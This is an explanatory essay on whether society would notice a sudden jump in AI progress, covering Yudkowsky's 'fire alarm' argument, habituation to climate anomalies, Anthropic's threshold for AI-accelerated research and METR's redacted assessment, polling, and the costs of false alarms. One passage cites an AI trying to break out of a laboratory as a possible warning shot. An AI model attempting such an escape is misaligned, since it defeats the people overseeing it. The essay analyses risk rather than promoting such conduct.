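One reason for the disagreement is that an impressive result is evidence about how hard the task was as well as about AI. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, Yudkowsky thought it mainly showed that a computer could play chess well without methods that worked on other tasks. He saw more general progress in AlphaGo, but knew others could reasonably say that Go had turned out to be easy too. The first impressive tasks AI completes will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated.

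Experts may not recognise the signs either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky concludes that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else estimates it from how hard the problem seems to them.

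The essay's readers offered several replies:

- One, who worked on applications of AI, answered that a lack of visible evidence for powerful AI is still weak evidence that nobody has built it.
- Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A society could choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone and train people to respond to it, though this reader thought the work on safety should already have begun.
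- A third objected that fire alarms exist because fires are common, whereas nobody has ever seen an AGI arrive.
- Others proposed asking researchers for their personal fire alarms, and how much warning each would give.

So far, the record mostly supports Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, but most people have not concluded that AGI is imminent. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A warning shot can frighten people even without the prior agreement on its meaning that a fire alarm requires.

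But discussing the possibility has become more respectable than Yudkowsky expected. He thought the signs would have to be blatant, and the end very near, before people felt able to say that AGI might be ten years away. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. Until that date has passed, nobody can tell whether the social barrier was weaker than Yudkowsky believed, or whether the experts are right and he was right about the timing.

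### Getting used to unusual conditions

Even clear signs can stop attracting attention if they last long enough. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this using 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature differed from its 1981–1990 average for that time of year. They allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

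People wrote more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But when the same unusual cold returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer remarked on it. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, and years two to four counted most:

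apparent departure = this year's temperature − weighted average of temperatures 2 to 8 years ago

This moving baseline can hide a large change. If a town warms by 0.05 degrees a year and its residents' baseline is, on average, four years old, every year seems about 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after 40 years, when the town has warmed by two degrees. When Moore and colleagues applied their version of this baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future, temperatures fell below it in 26 percent of years, despite great warming over the century.

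Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Mood was still worse in extreme temperatures after five to ten years of continuous exposure, so not posting about the weather was a poor sign that people had adapted to it.

Something similar may happen with AI, since few people now remark on a chatbot that can hold a conversation. But the timescale must be shorter. Even if the time horizon doubles only every 196 days, it grows 13-fold in two years. If people compared AI with what they were used to two or more years ago, every new model would astonish them, so they probably compare it with the model they used last month.

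A moving baseline also hides steady progress better than it hides a change in the rate of progress. If people compare each model with one from a year earlier, and time horizons double every 196 days, the new model's time horizon will always look about 3.6 times as long, however far AI has come in total. If the doubling time falls to 89 days, it will look about 17 times as long. People who are used to steady progress could still notice that change, provided they use AI for tasks on which it is improving.

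Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to than average temperatures. By analogy, an accident or cyberattack might hold public attention longer than rising test scores. Their study can't confirm this for AI, and even for the climate they had only preliminary evidence linking remarks about the weather to belief in global warming.

### A threshold for faster AI research

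A written threshold stays fixed, while a person's sense of what is normal shifts. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is for a year's progress to equal two years' progress at the baseline pace. That pace must be at least as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects all of this.

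Anthropic had to clarify an earlier version because readers could take it to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. The difference is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both greater computing power and better methods. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives both equal weight:

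pace of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling this pace with the same computing power would take nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the likely range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which seems consistent with this estimate. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

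#### What METR found

METR studied the acceleration from inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

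The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at that pace would put Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its old trend. In AI Impacts' terms, this is a change of rate, far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR says the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

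METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

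Access to unreleased models also affects whether the data look like a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who sees only public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out and show a faster trend. Outsiders may therefore see a jump where insiders see a faster trend, even if both groups read their own data correctly.

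#### Met by expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

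There is good reason to count expectations as well as test scores, because scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. In October, for example, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

The drawback is that outsiders can't test an expectation until the future models exist, and only then if Anthropic has said what it expected.

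| Conclusion | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster | Released models' scores on public tests | Most scores of unreleased models |
| AI causes most of the acceleration | Whether METR's published reasoning makes sense | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic has met its threshold | The policy's wording, and later models' progress | Which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects and when |

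Outsiders therefore depend on METR's judgment. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic couldn't stop METR from disclosing that redactions had occurred. But before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

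Saying only whether a number is above or below a threshold leaves out how close it is, as an all-or-nothing test score does. In an earlier dispute, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

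METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thought by November that Anthropic had already crossed it. People who accept the same written definition of a threshold can still disagree about whether it has been crossed.

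This alarm also triggers only a limited response. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the threshold Anthropic commits to pursue certain goals from a public safety roadmap. Its plans include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for threats from people or AI systems, but the company would not commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom that it had met the threshold. In Yudkowsky's account, an alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else heard it. A securities filing is unlikely to have that effect because few people read them.

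### What public concern responds to

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, a majority of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that worries about AI crossed party lines. But "too fast" is a judgment about whether society can cope, so the poll is weak evidence of whether people see progress as sudden. Someone who thinks AI has improved steadily for ten years can still want it to slow down.

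The poll followed several events in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra and announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One poll can't separate the effects of these events, or show how many people already held the same view in August.

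Other evidence makes it doubtful that public concern closely follows capability. Members of the public on the LEAP panel hardly changed their expectations while superforecasters changed theirs a great deal, perhaps because most people don't see the scores that would show an acceleration.

A resignation is easier to understand than a benchmark. A warning from someone who gave up a job at a leading AI company to make it may also be more credible than one from a chief executive who is still building the technology. Politicians seem to find warnings from inside the industry useful too, since they can cite them without explaining technical data. Nextgov, which published Croxton's article, also reported that Senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech in November to criticise technology leaders who warn that their own AI risks human extinction.

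Specialists respond to different evidence. Cotra considered METR's assessment the biggest news about AI risk in roughly two years, although it consisted largely of estimates and redactions. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, changed his forecast only slightly and was surprised that so many others were surprised. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

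People can also pay attention to an event without being worried by it. After Sputnik, officials misjudged public alarm by relying on the volume of news coverage. Any survey that follows the same people through such events should include separate questions about how fast they think AI is improving, whether they think it has jumped and how worried they are.

### The cost of each mistake

Presenting a steady trend as a jump can cause needless alarm, and people who later learn about the trend may stop trusting whoever raised the alarm. The evidence for these effects is mostly anecdotal. For example, Yudkowsky could not recall a fire alarm that had signaled a real fire. He still leaves the building when one sounds, but one of his readers admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms. If companies describe every AI release as a breakthrough, the public may dismiss a real discontinuity as more advertising.

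Presenting a real jump or a change of rate as business as usual can delay action. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR complained that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. Moore and colleagues warn of a related problem in climate policy. Governments tend to act during short periods of public attention, and if people quickly get used to worsening conditions, those periods may end before anything has changed.

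How sure someone should be before acting depends on the relative size of the two costs. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

chance that the danger is real > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of delay)

If delay would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a chance of about 9 percent that a warning is right is enough to justify acting on it. If the harms are equal, the chance has to exceed one half. The threshold can therefore differ between measures. Testing models more often or publishing more data does little harm if the warning is wrong, so it makes sense on weak evidence, while halting development would need either stronger evidence or a much larger danger. False alarms also reduce trust, so each one may do more harm than the last.

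AI progress that follows a steady trend isn't necessarily safe. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would never depart from its curve, but it would double about 12 times while a government took three years to pass a law. Officials who wait for a sudden jump before they act could do nothing that whole time.
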